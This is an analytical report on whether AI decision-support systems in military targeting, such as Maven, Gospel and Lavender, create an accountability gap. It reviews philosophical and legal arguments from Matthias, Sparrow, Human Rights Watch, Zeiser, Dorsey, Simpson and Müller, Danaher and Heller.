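# The accountability gap in AI-supported military targeting, and whether assigning every function to a named person can close it

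## How AI enters targeting decisions, and what it means to answer for them

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide whom or what to attack, choose the weapon, carry out the strike and judge its results. Commanders have long relied on large staffs of intelligence analysts, planners and lawyers for this work. Over the past decade, several armed forces have given part of that staff work to AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), software that uses artificial intelligence to gather, rank or recommend information for a human decision. Israel has used such systems in Gaza, Ukraine has used them against Russia's invasion, and the United States has used them in its 2026 war with Iran.

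Critics fear that AI-supported targeting opens an accountability gap, in which a strike harms people who should not have been attacked and someone ought to answer for it, but there is no one who can fittingly or practically be made to. One reply is that this is a failure of organisation, which can be fixed by assigning every function in the system's life, from maintaining target data to reviewing strikes, to a named person. To judge that reply, one needs to know where the software enters a targeting decision and what a person takes on by "answering" for a strike.

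### From objectives to assessment

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. National versions differ, but Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) condenses several into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result.

Political leaders and senior commanders set the objectives, and software plays its smallest role at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that AI support for high-level operational intent was more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming models may influence the goals planners choose.

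The work of finding targets, listing them and matching weapons to them has changed far more. Intelligence personnel traditionally did most of it; *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that they perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Analysts used to watch drone video themselves, and by 2019 American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of it. Image-recognition software now marks vehicles, buildings and weapons in such footage. Other programs compare people's calls, journeys and contacts with those of known suspects and flag anyone who resembles them. Skynet, an early program of the US National Security Agency, scored Pakistani mobile-phone users in this way to find couriers for terrorist groups. Weapons specialists used to work out which munition suited a target and what else it would destroy; software can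 now propose the munition and help estimate the harm to civilians.

Lawyers and, in some forces, policy advisers review the proposed strike. According to a 2026 opinion article in War on the Rocks, British doctrine has the legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike and the policy adviser consider whether it should. A ranking can't settle a case like the article's hypothetical example, in which an enemy commander is a lawful target but also a party to secret ceasefire talks. People still formally conduct the review, but they now use material that software has selected for them.

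During mission execution, operators and aircrew confirm the target, track it and release the weapon. Software can update the target's position, or alert an operator when a particular person reaches a particular place, as Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly does using mobile-phone locations. AI-DSS can also help analysts assess the damage and write reports afterwards. A report that counts a dead civilian as a fighter hides the error from any later inquiry and can become data for the next round of target selection.

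The phases overlap and repeat, and a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three, so the officer who approves a strike is often the last of many people who shaped it. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which theorists of responsibility call the problem of many hands. Large staffs had this problem before AI, but older decision-support programs followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input, as when calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. With systems that learn patterns from data, it is often hard to trace how an output was produced, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on these systems early in the cycle can obscure how a decision to attack came about.

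### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its user decides beforehand in general terms, such as what type of target to attack, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. With an AI-DSS, a person decides whether to attack each target. If the software mistakes a civilian for a combatant, an autonomous weapon will attack unless something prevents it, whereas an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

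On paper, a person always has the chance to stop a software error before it causes a death. How much that person contributes can vary even within one machine. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on configuration, rules of engagement and command as much as on design. They describe an AI decision-support system as a "de facto" autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Speed makes passive approval more likely, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

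A fictional case in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars, shows how this could happen without anybody intending it. Software flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a text. The analyst on shift cannot read the dialect, the duty translator is unavailable, and the automatic translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency protocol. The system matches the phone to a man named Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the level at which it classifies people as members of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Command quickly signs off and sends a drone, whose software identifies crates and "military-aged males". The analyst urgently recommends a strike. The case shows that a person can act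 at every step and still add almost nothing to the machine's assessment, but it is simplified and comes from a critic of these systems, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen.

General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said that his command had built a system able to attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. War on the Rocks divides the day by a thousand and gets roughly 86 seconds per decision. This is not the time each reviewer had, because teams work in parallel and staffs prepare many targets long before a war. Even so, giving each of a thousand targets a day one hour of one person's attention would require more than forty reviewers at work at any moment, day and night.

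### The Maven Smart System

Much of that tempo comes from the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to drone video. Google took part at first but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018.

Maven shows its users a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other feeds, from more than 150 sources by Palantir's account. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes yellow boxes around potential targets, blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender that proposes which weapon to use on each target. Users can move a detection into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff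 previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine separate systems.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. On October 1 the Marine Corps opened accounts to personnel at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*). Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 Iranian targets in 38 days, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials' figure of more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. These numbers come from people promoting the system, and they don't distinguish targets the software proposed from those analysts already had on their lists.

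Responsibility for running Maven is changing hands. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which means a dedicated line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the order moves administration and oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had run much of the programme, to the Pentagon's AI office. The undersecretariat for research and engineering takes over the formal authorisation of the system, and the Army handles the contracts. Feinberg set a deadline of the end of September, but press reports from the following weeks do not confirm that the Pentagon met it. Contractors operate the software on the government's behalf, and it has drawn on Claude, a language model made by another company, Anthropic.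 Many institutions are therefore involved in a strike that Maven supports, in addition to the individual analysts and pilots.

Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven could in theory turn from a tool that proposes targets for human review into one the military does its targeting "off of".

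Israel has comparable systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends targets from pooled intelligence and leaves formal authorisation to a person, though reports describe a process designed to move through targets quickly. Lavender reportedly rates individuals as suspected members of armed groups.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

A Pentagon official told CNN in 2026 that the operator of an AI tool and the operator's commanders, not the software, are responsible for using it lawfully. Few would dispute this, partly because "responsibility" has several meanings and people can agree while having different ones in mind. Suppose the strike in the Airwars story goes ahead and the crates turn out to hold flour.

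In the weakest sense, being responsible for the deaths means having helped to cause them. This applies to the analyst, the commander and the drone crew, but also to the faulty translation, which cannot be held accountable.

A person who causes harm deserves blame for it only if they did something wrong and had enough knowledge and freedom to have done otherwise. Gary Corn, formerly deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that investigators of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. If the analyst reasonably trusted the translation, she caused the deaths but does not deserve blame for them.

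Legal liability depends on what a given body of law requires, and it does not always match blame. A state may owe compensation even though no individual was at fault. A careless officer may escape conviction because the prosecution cannot prove mens rea, the mental state the crime requires, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.

Answerability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and face judgment on it. It does not presuppose guilt, so a commander must explain a strike even if her explanation clears her.

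The duty to prevent harm exists before anyone has died. Somebody should have tested the translation software on the regional dialect, and somebody should have made sure a translator was on call.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that if responsibility has several senses, it can be missing in several ways. Earlier writers had worried mainly about blame for the acts of machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that there are at least four connected problems, with organisational and legal as well as technical causes, and that some can arise with software that does not learn.

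A *culpability gap* exists when a wrong seems to call for blame but nobody can fairly bear it. In Christo's case, the engineers chose a threshold of seven that performed well in tests, the analyst followed the protocol, and the commander relied on a report that looked complete. Each may have a sound excuse, so there may be no part of the event for which anyone can fairly be blamed.

A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot understand and explain their own conduct, to themselves and to one another. When a colleague asks the analyst why she took Christo for a fighter, she can reply that the system scored him at seven. She cannot say why those calls and journeys produced that score, so she has no reason of her own to defend or reconsider.

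A *public accountability gap* opens when citizens and their representatives cannot get an explanation from a public body. For example, a parliamentary committee may ask which data put the community centre on the list, but get no answer because the ministry cannot reconstruct it or the supplier treats the model as a trade secret. Military secrecy could also prevent an explanation of a strike planned without AI, so AI is only one source of this gap.

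An *active responsibility gap* arises earlier, when the people who design, control or use a system lack sufficient awareness of their duties to prevent harm, or the ability or motivation to fulfil them. A developer who improves a translation model for general use may not know that two of its words can set off an emergency protocol, so it never occurs to her to test for that.

The proposal to give every function an owner addresses this last gap most directly, because it tells people in advance what they are responsible for. This report uses "no-gap allocation requirement" as a name for a family of such proposals, though no treaty, statute or military directive appears to use the phrase. They all require every function in the system's lifecycle, from the first statement of requirement through design, testing, purchase, fielding, use and updates to review and retirement, to have a function owner,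 a person or office named in the records as responsible for it. In Christo's case, the records would have to name an owner for the dialect tests, the threshold of seven, the three-minute limit and the translators' roster.

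## The case that nobody is answerable

The philosophers who first described the gap argued that some machines behave in ways for which it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible, whatever the records contain. Naming an owner for the threshold of seven would satisfy a critic who thinks the military forgot to name one, but it would not answer this argument. The philosophers had in mind machines that act by themselves, so their argument has to change a good deal before it fits software that advises a person.

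### Machines that learn

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave the problem its usual name. It starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator answers for the results, because the operating manual told her what to expect and so gave her control. If the machine departs from the specification, the maker answers. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

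1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. Makers and operators control an ordinary machine because it follows a specification that they can inspect and correct.
3. A machine that learns changes its own rules of behaviour while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
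4. Therefore, for some of what such machines do, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the system has altered its own settings since it left the factory. Better engineering could not have removed every such error, because a system that learns this way has to make some. In Matthias's view, a good average record does not settle who is responsible when a lift fails, even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their optimum.

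Matthias argues that having a person check the machine's work is not always a workable remedy. His example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if there were enough experts to do this for every machine, the machines would be unnecessary. He thinks supervision is also impossible where the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast for her to follow. Armed forces want targeting software for similar reasons, since it gets through more material than their analysts can.

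The argument is most convincing for machines that keep learning while in use. Engineers can test a neural network after training it, although, as Matthias points out, they can infer what it has learned only from how it behaves. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warning of its dangers. This leaves room for holding people responsible for the decision to use a risky machine, even if they are not responsible for each thing it does. Matthias does not want to ban such machines, and he thinks society will not give them up. He wants a way to deal with the gap in moral practice and the law.

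### Sparrow's robot and the surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a harsher conclusion for war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. It has something like a reason, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly face one here runs roughly as follows:

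1. It is ethical to use a weapon only if there is someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers and its commander control whom it attacks, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold them responsible for its attacks.
3. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
4. There are no other candidates.
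5. Therefore it is unethical to use weapons that are autonomous to this degree.

Sparrow defends the demand for a responsible person mainly on grounds of respect. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who made the decision and why. The demand also has a practical basis, since prosecutors cannot try a war crime if they cannot identify who committed it. He accepts that perhaps no one is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that *typically* kill without anyone being responsible. He includes anti-personnel mines because nobody decides which particular person a mine will kill.

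Sparrow then considers who might be responsible, beginning with the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway accepts that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

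Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are autonomous only in the sense that they are somewhat unpredictable, and in 2007 he thought existing weapons were still of this kind. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence that choice but do not determine it. She would be punished for a decision she did not control.

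Holding the robot morally responsible would imply that it would be appropriate to punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment has to involve suffering. Damaging the robot or switching it off would count as punishment only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it amends if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to die in place of human soldiers, because its death would matter as much as theirs.

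Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons could remain for a long time in the position child soldiers are in now. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but the child does not understand enough to deserve punishment for them. Armies that insist the commander answer for the robot treat her unjustly, but excusing her is an injustice to the people the robot kills.

The case depends heavily on whether the commander is responsible. Sparrow replies to the artillery comparison that armed forces promote "smart" weapons as more reliable than shells, so their autonomy can't consist merely in being unpredictable. This reply isn't decisive, because a weapon can hit the right target more often than artillery does and still fail in ways no one can foresee, and a commander who knows this chooses to run the risk. To show that she isn't responsible, Sparrow needs a machine that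 makes decisions in some fuller sense than acting unpredictably, and he deliberately leaves open whether any machine does.

### From a missing defendant to a ban

The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap". Its report *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and published ahead of a United Nations meeting on these weapons in Geneva, developed that warning into a detailed legal case for prohibiting them.

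The case concerns individuals and companies rather than states. Human Rights Watch thinks it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used the weapon responsible, but that this would not substitute for personal accountability, which deters future offenders and shows victims that someone has been condemned for what happened to them. An operator who deployed a robot intending to kill civilians would be criminally liable, but one who neither intended nor foresaw the attack seldom would be, because she would lack the necessary mens rea.

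Prosecutors might then turn to command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch finds several obstacles. A robot has no intentions, so it commits no crime that its commander could have failed to prevent. The commander may have had no warning of its actions. The commander also cannot punish a robot, or stop it if it acts too fast or communications fail. Formal authority over the weapon would not be enough, because the doctrine requires actual control. A court can at least convict a human soldier who commits an atrocity nobody foresaw, but a robot could commit several before any human had a duty to intervene.

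Suing for damages would rarely work, at least in the United States. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, wartime immunity protected both the US government and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon from lawsuits. A fund that paid victims without proof of fault would avoid this obstacle, but it would not establish who was to blame.

To get from these failures to a ban, Human Rights Watch must also show that restricting the weapons to places without civilians would not be enough. It argues that such limits tend not to hold. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. The case for a ban therefore rests on both the accountability gap and a prediction about how states will behave. Someone who accepted the gap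 but doubted the prediction could reasonably ask for tight restrictions and new liability laws instead.

*Mind the Gap* explicitly excludes weapons over which a human operator exercises effective review and a veto. In principle, this rules out all decision support. But Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is too limited to make a practical difference, which is close to what Blanchard and Bruun mean by a "de facto" autonomous weapon. Whether the 2015 argument applies to a platform such as Maven therefore depends on how effective the human review is.

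### When a person does decide

Sparrow recognized in 2007 that putting a human in charge might not be enough to make someone answerable. He described a planned cockpit display for fighter pilots, in which software would interpret radar and other data and show nearby objects as icons marked friend or foe. The pilot would decide whether to fire, but she would rely on the software to identify the target. Sparrow asked whether we could still hold her responsible if the icon was wrong, but he did not answer the question.

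With decision support, there is at least a person who might be answerable, such as the analyst who confirms Christo's score in the Airwars story. Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that something can still be missing in such cases. He separates three questions about a decision: whom to blame for it, who can explain and justify it, and whose decision it really was. The third concerns what he calls attributability. A decision is attributable to a person if it expresses her own values, as a lenient sentence expresses a judge's lenient outlook.

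Zeiser's main example is Susan, who recruits staff for a large company. If she read every application herself, her choice would reflect what she cares about, such as diversity, team spirit and a good work ethic without workaholism. She is short of time, so she uses a program that ranks the candidates. She understands in general how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or what it does with a candidate's stated commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendation, the choice is less her own, even if the program has made no mistake. By Zeiser's definition, an attributability gap arises when a person uses a tool that presupposes values she has not endorsed, and those values significantly influence the outcome.

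Hidden reasons are therefore only part of the problem. Susan can't endorse reasons she can't see, and Zeiser does not think it is enough for the program's weights to happen to match her values. But even if she can see exactly how the program weighs the candidates, she might disagree with it. An explanation then won't make the decision hers, and she needs to be able to change the weights. Current methods of explanation are also limited. A heat map can show which part of an image a program relied on, but the user still has to judge whether relying on that part made sense.

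A military might answer that its software only supplies information and leaves value judgments to people. Zeiser thinks this helps, since a program that labels a mole "potentially cancerous" leaves people to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. But the program's designers still had to decide what to measure, which data to use and which errors to tolerate. The designers of Matthias's lung-cancer program chose to accept many false alarms in order to miss very few cancers. Designers of a program that identifies fighters face a similar choice, but each false alarm is a civilian wrongly identified as a fighter. The "seven out of ten" beside Christo's name depends on that choice, but the analyst who sees the score isn't told what the designers chose.

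Zeiser takes his examples from hiring, medicine and other civilian work. His argument is weaker for much of what soldiers do, because a targeting officer is supposed to apply the law and her orders whether or not they express her own values. Zeiser himself says that attributability comes in degrees, that people constantly rely on the judgement of others, and that a gap is a problem only where individual judgement matters. He also accepts that a person who carelessly trusts an opaque program may deserve blame for it. An attributability gap therefore means that the person who approved a decision may be unable to defend it as her own, but someone may still be to blame for it.

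### Judgement before the moment of approval

Proportionality is one part of targeting where individual judgement does matter. The laws of war forbid an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The two have no common unit, so the usual test is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the circumstances.

The international lawyer Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that AI-DSS can weaken this judgement well before anyone approves a strike. Drawing partly on joint work with Marta Bo, she criticises the common assumption that errors in such software are not critical because a human will correct them. A commander considering a strike may be looking at a target list and a casualty estimate that she did not produce. Dorsey particularly fears that the estimate will replace the commander's judgement.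 Some militaries set a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, known as a non-combatant casualty cutoff value. A commander who sees an estimate below the ceiling may take that as proof that the harm is not excessive, although the ceiling does not measure the value of the particular target.

Israel's Lavender system may show how this works in practice. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026) summarises reporting by The Guardian, based on Israeli intelligence sources, that Lavender at one stage listed up to 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants, and that the military decided in advance how many civilian deaths were acceptable for some categories of strike. If so, much of the weighing of civilian deaths was done before any officer looked at a particular man.

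Laura Crompton, a philosopher who studies the same problem outside the military, cites research in which decision support influenced its users' decisions, sometimes greatly (*The decision-point-dilemma*, 2021). She worries that it may become hard to find a point in the process where the decision was purely human. Richard Moyes, of the campaign group Article 36, told Invezz that military commanders' decisions stop being meaningful if they don't know where the information on their screens came from or how recent it is.

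Dorsey's note is a warning, and she does not measure how often commanders defer to the numbers. She also says that militaries were turning legal judgements into figures before AI, and that the same tools can help protect civilians. Her argument mostly shifts responsibility to other people rather than removing it. An officer set the casualty ceiling, and a team decided how the software would estimate deaths. They may bear more responsibility than the person who approved the strike, but an inquiry that examines only the approval will not identify them.

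### Boulanin's narrower claim

According to Invezz, Vincent Boulanin, who directs the programme on AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, makes the more careful claim that violations of the law become much harder in practice to trace and attribute to someone when AI is involved. In his view, the law still applies, and states can still bear responsibility for unlawful acts and courts can still try individuals for war crimes. He told Invezz that states have agreed at the UN that humans must retain responsibility for autonomous weapons, because machines cannot answer for violations of the law.

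Boulanin gives four reasons why responsibility is hard to establish when autonomous weapons are used. Lawyers disagree about how some rules of war apply to autonomous systems. The unpredictability of AI adds to existing disputes over when states and individuals are responsible. Many people take part in developing and using the systems. And because the systems are opaque, investigators struggle to connect an incident to anyone's conduct. The number of people involved and the opacity are also familiar problems in decision support. The legal uncertainty applies less there, since a human who approves a target is bound by rules that courts have long applied to humans.

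Digital logs could in theory help investigators, Boulanin says, but he warns that their practical implications are not well understood. Invezz adds that investigators would need access to the logs, proof that nobody had tampered with them, and a legal way to use them to establish responsibility. In March 2026 it knew of no settled, high-profile precedent in any major legal system for reconstructing an AI-assisted strike in court. Michael Schmitt, a prominent scholar of the law of armed conflict, sees a similar difficulty. He says the law still applies to autonomous systems, but it is hard to establish who made which decision, on what information and with what intent. These are expert opinions in a news article, and they don't rest on a count of failed investigations. They assume much less than Sparrow does, however, because data can be lost whether or not machines make choices.

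### Three versions of the critique

People who say that nobody is answerable for an AI-supported strike may mean that no one is responsible in principle, that responsibility is divided among too many people, or that someone is responsible but nobody can prove it. Answering one of these claims may not answer the others.

Matthias and Sparrow hold that in some cases no one is responsible in principle. Answering them requires either finding a person who had enough knowledge and control to be held responsible fairly, or showing that she doesn't need control over the particular outcome because she knowingly accepted the risk of it. Writing a name in a register does neither. If the named officer had no control, holding her responsible would be the same injustice that Sparrow feared for the commander. But their argument is weakest when applied to decision support, because a person approves each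 attack. It holds there only when she has so little time or information that her approval adds nothing.

When responsibility is spread too thinly, the difficulty is known as the problem of many hands. In Christo's case, the people involved include whoever set the threshold, the three-minute limit and the translators' roster. A solution would have to divide the work beforehand into shares large enough for each person to answer for. Someone would also have to be responsible for how the shares combine, since a threshold and a time limit can each be sensible alone but dangerous together. Schulzke replies to Sparrow along these lines in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do. That model is promising for people in the chain, but the contractors who build and run much of the software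 are not in it in the same way.

The version of this case closest to Boulanin's and Schmitt's is about proof. Suppose the screen showed the analyst that the translation was doubtful and she recklessly ignored this. She is responsible, but an inquiry can establish this only if somebody recorded what the screen showed, which version of the software produced it and how long she looked. Better explanations at the time of the decision would also help. The philosopher Schmidt argues in *That wasn't me!* that we can hold recruiters accountable for the result if they understand the reasons behind an automated recommendation and follow it anyway. The same should be true of an analyst. But the records also have to reach someone with the authority to judge them. If a ministry named an owner for every function and kept perfect logs but classified them all, Christo's family would still not learn who was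 responsible for his death.

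## The case that AI creates no new gap

Those who reject the critique make three different claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false. Some philosophers hold that people who knowingly use an unpredictable weapon are responsible for the risk they take. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that soldiers' honest mistakes already go unpunished, so machines add little to the problem. Governments such as the United Kingdom's say that existing law already covers the new technology.

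### Responsibility for taking a risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They accept that a killing can leave no one fully responsible. Their example is the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys, whose parents, they assume, could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony abducted children for the Lord's Resistance Army, armed them and led them into attacks, and they see no doubt that he and his lieutenants are responsible for the people those children killed. They argue that even in a good cause, it is negligent to give a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone. In their view, people who send a machine into battle are no less responsible because it can almost make its own decisions.

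Others reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argues that being in command can itself make a superior morally responsible. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), finds it incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If it does not really decide, its apparent decision is the product of many earlier decisions by people. He wrote in a 2017 post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, that there are "no killer robots, just us". His account suits decision support well, since nobody claims that a target list decides anything. But it replaces one missing responsible person with many contributors,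 which brings back the problem of many hands.

Daniel Tigard goes furthest in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. He may be right, but that does not mean any particular army has adapted.

### How many mistakes are acceptable

Simpson and Müller do find a different gap, in blame, which they illustrate with a bridge. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have taken money better spent elsewhere. They use the term *tolerance level* for how reliable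 a system ought to be.

A weapon's tolerance level might permit it to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If regulators set that level properly, engineers built the weapon to meet it and commanders used it only as intended, nobody is to blame for the attack on the non-combatant. Simpson and Müller call this the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". People who are not to blame can still have obligations. A company that sells a malaria drug, knowing that it will cause hallucinations in a few patients, is responsible for that harm and may owe compensation, even if it is right to sell the drug.

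Deciding what level is acceptable requires considering how risk is distributed, as well as how many people die. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 of them will die. Halving everyone's risk would save 20. Another policy would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only about 11 people would die, but the million could fairly object that the policy makes others safer by putting them in more danger. A third policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the other half. About ten people would die, and nobody could make the same objection, because nobody would be in more danger than before.

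Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble this last policy, because the attacker's soldiers stay out of danger and enemy civilians may also be safer. They require a civilian's risk of unjust death from the operations of a force that includes autonomous weapons to be lower than her risk from an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows. They admit that whether real weapons will achieve this is a deep and difficult question.

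An AI-DSS could fail their test even if it were more accurate than the analysts it assists. Both quantities measure the danger to a civilian from all of a force's operations, which depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Suppose a staff working by hand approves 100 strikes in a week, and five hit the wrong people. With software, it approves 1,000 a week, and 20 hit the wrong people. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 2%, but there are four times as many wrongful strikes. Unless the extra strikes shorten the war or replace cruder attacks, civilians are in more danger.

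The argument from risk is a strong answer to Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be responsible, but much depends on what the officer knew. Every officer knows that software makes mistakes, and if that were enough to make her responsible, she would be responsible for every failure of every tool. In the Airwars story, the engineers who chose the threshold of seven had test results, while the commander had only a report that looked complete. The engineers took the risk more knowingly than she did, although she approved the strike. The argument also helps little if the test results no longer exist, or if a dozen people each accepted a small part of the risk.

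### Could a gap be welcome?

Simpson and Müller think that some deaths for which nobody is to blame can be acceptable. John Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility. In an earlier essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, he had looked to legal doctrines about people who direct the actions of others for ways to close such gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) starts from choices in which important moral claims conflict and no option satisfies them all. A doctor with one ventilator and two equally sick patients faces such a choice. She can persuade herself that it was not tragic, make it and live with the distress, or pass it to a colleague, who will then bear the distress. A machine feels no distress, so letting it choose could spare everyone, provided people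 accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

This is hard to extend to killing civilians. The doctor owes the same care to both patients, and both might have agreed in advance to let a machine choose. A civilian under attack has made no such agreement, and the relief goes to the army that kills her. Many wrongful strikes are also mistakes rather than tragic choices. If Christo's crates held flour, there was no conflict between his life and a military need. Somebody misidentified him, and better checks might have prevented it. An army that never has to answer for such errors has less reason to make those checks.

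Danaher's argument fits proportionality decisions better, since a commander may have to accept that some civilians will die in a lawful attack. Even then, feeling the burden of that choice may help restrain the commander. Sparrow insisted that the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who made the decision, and the difficulty of the decision does not weaken their claim.

### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

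In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible. He denies that this gap is a reason to ban them, since it would have to be larger than the one that exists when states fight with human soldiers alone.

Heller argues that this existing gap is large, because an honest mistake of fact rules out the mens rea needed to convict someone of a war crime. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime. Neither has a drone operator who attacks mourners at a funeral because he thinks they are Taliban fighters, or a soldier who shoots a small child because he thinks the child's stuffed animal is a grenade. According to Heller, no court could convict them of a war crime even if their beliefs were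 grossly negligent. The same is true of accidents, such as when wind carries bombs meant for a military base into a civilian area and the bombardier had no reason to expect it.

Heller also thinks that critics exaggerate the problem of many hands. There is no gap as long as one of the people involved had the required state of mind, so involving more people can make a conviction more likely. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon did not know that it could not tell the uniforms apart, but the programmer who tested it did. A court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, even though it could not convict the officer.

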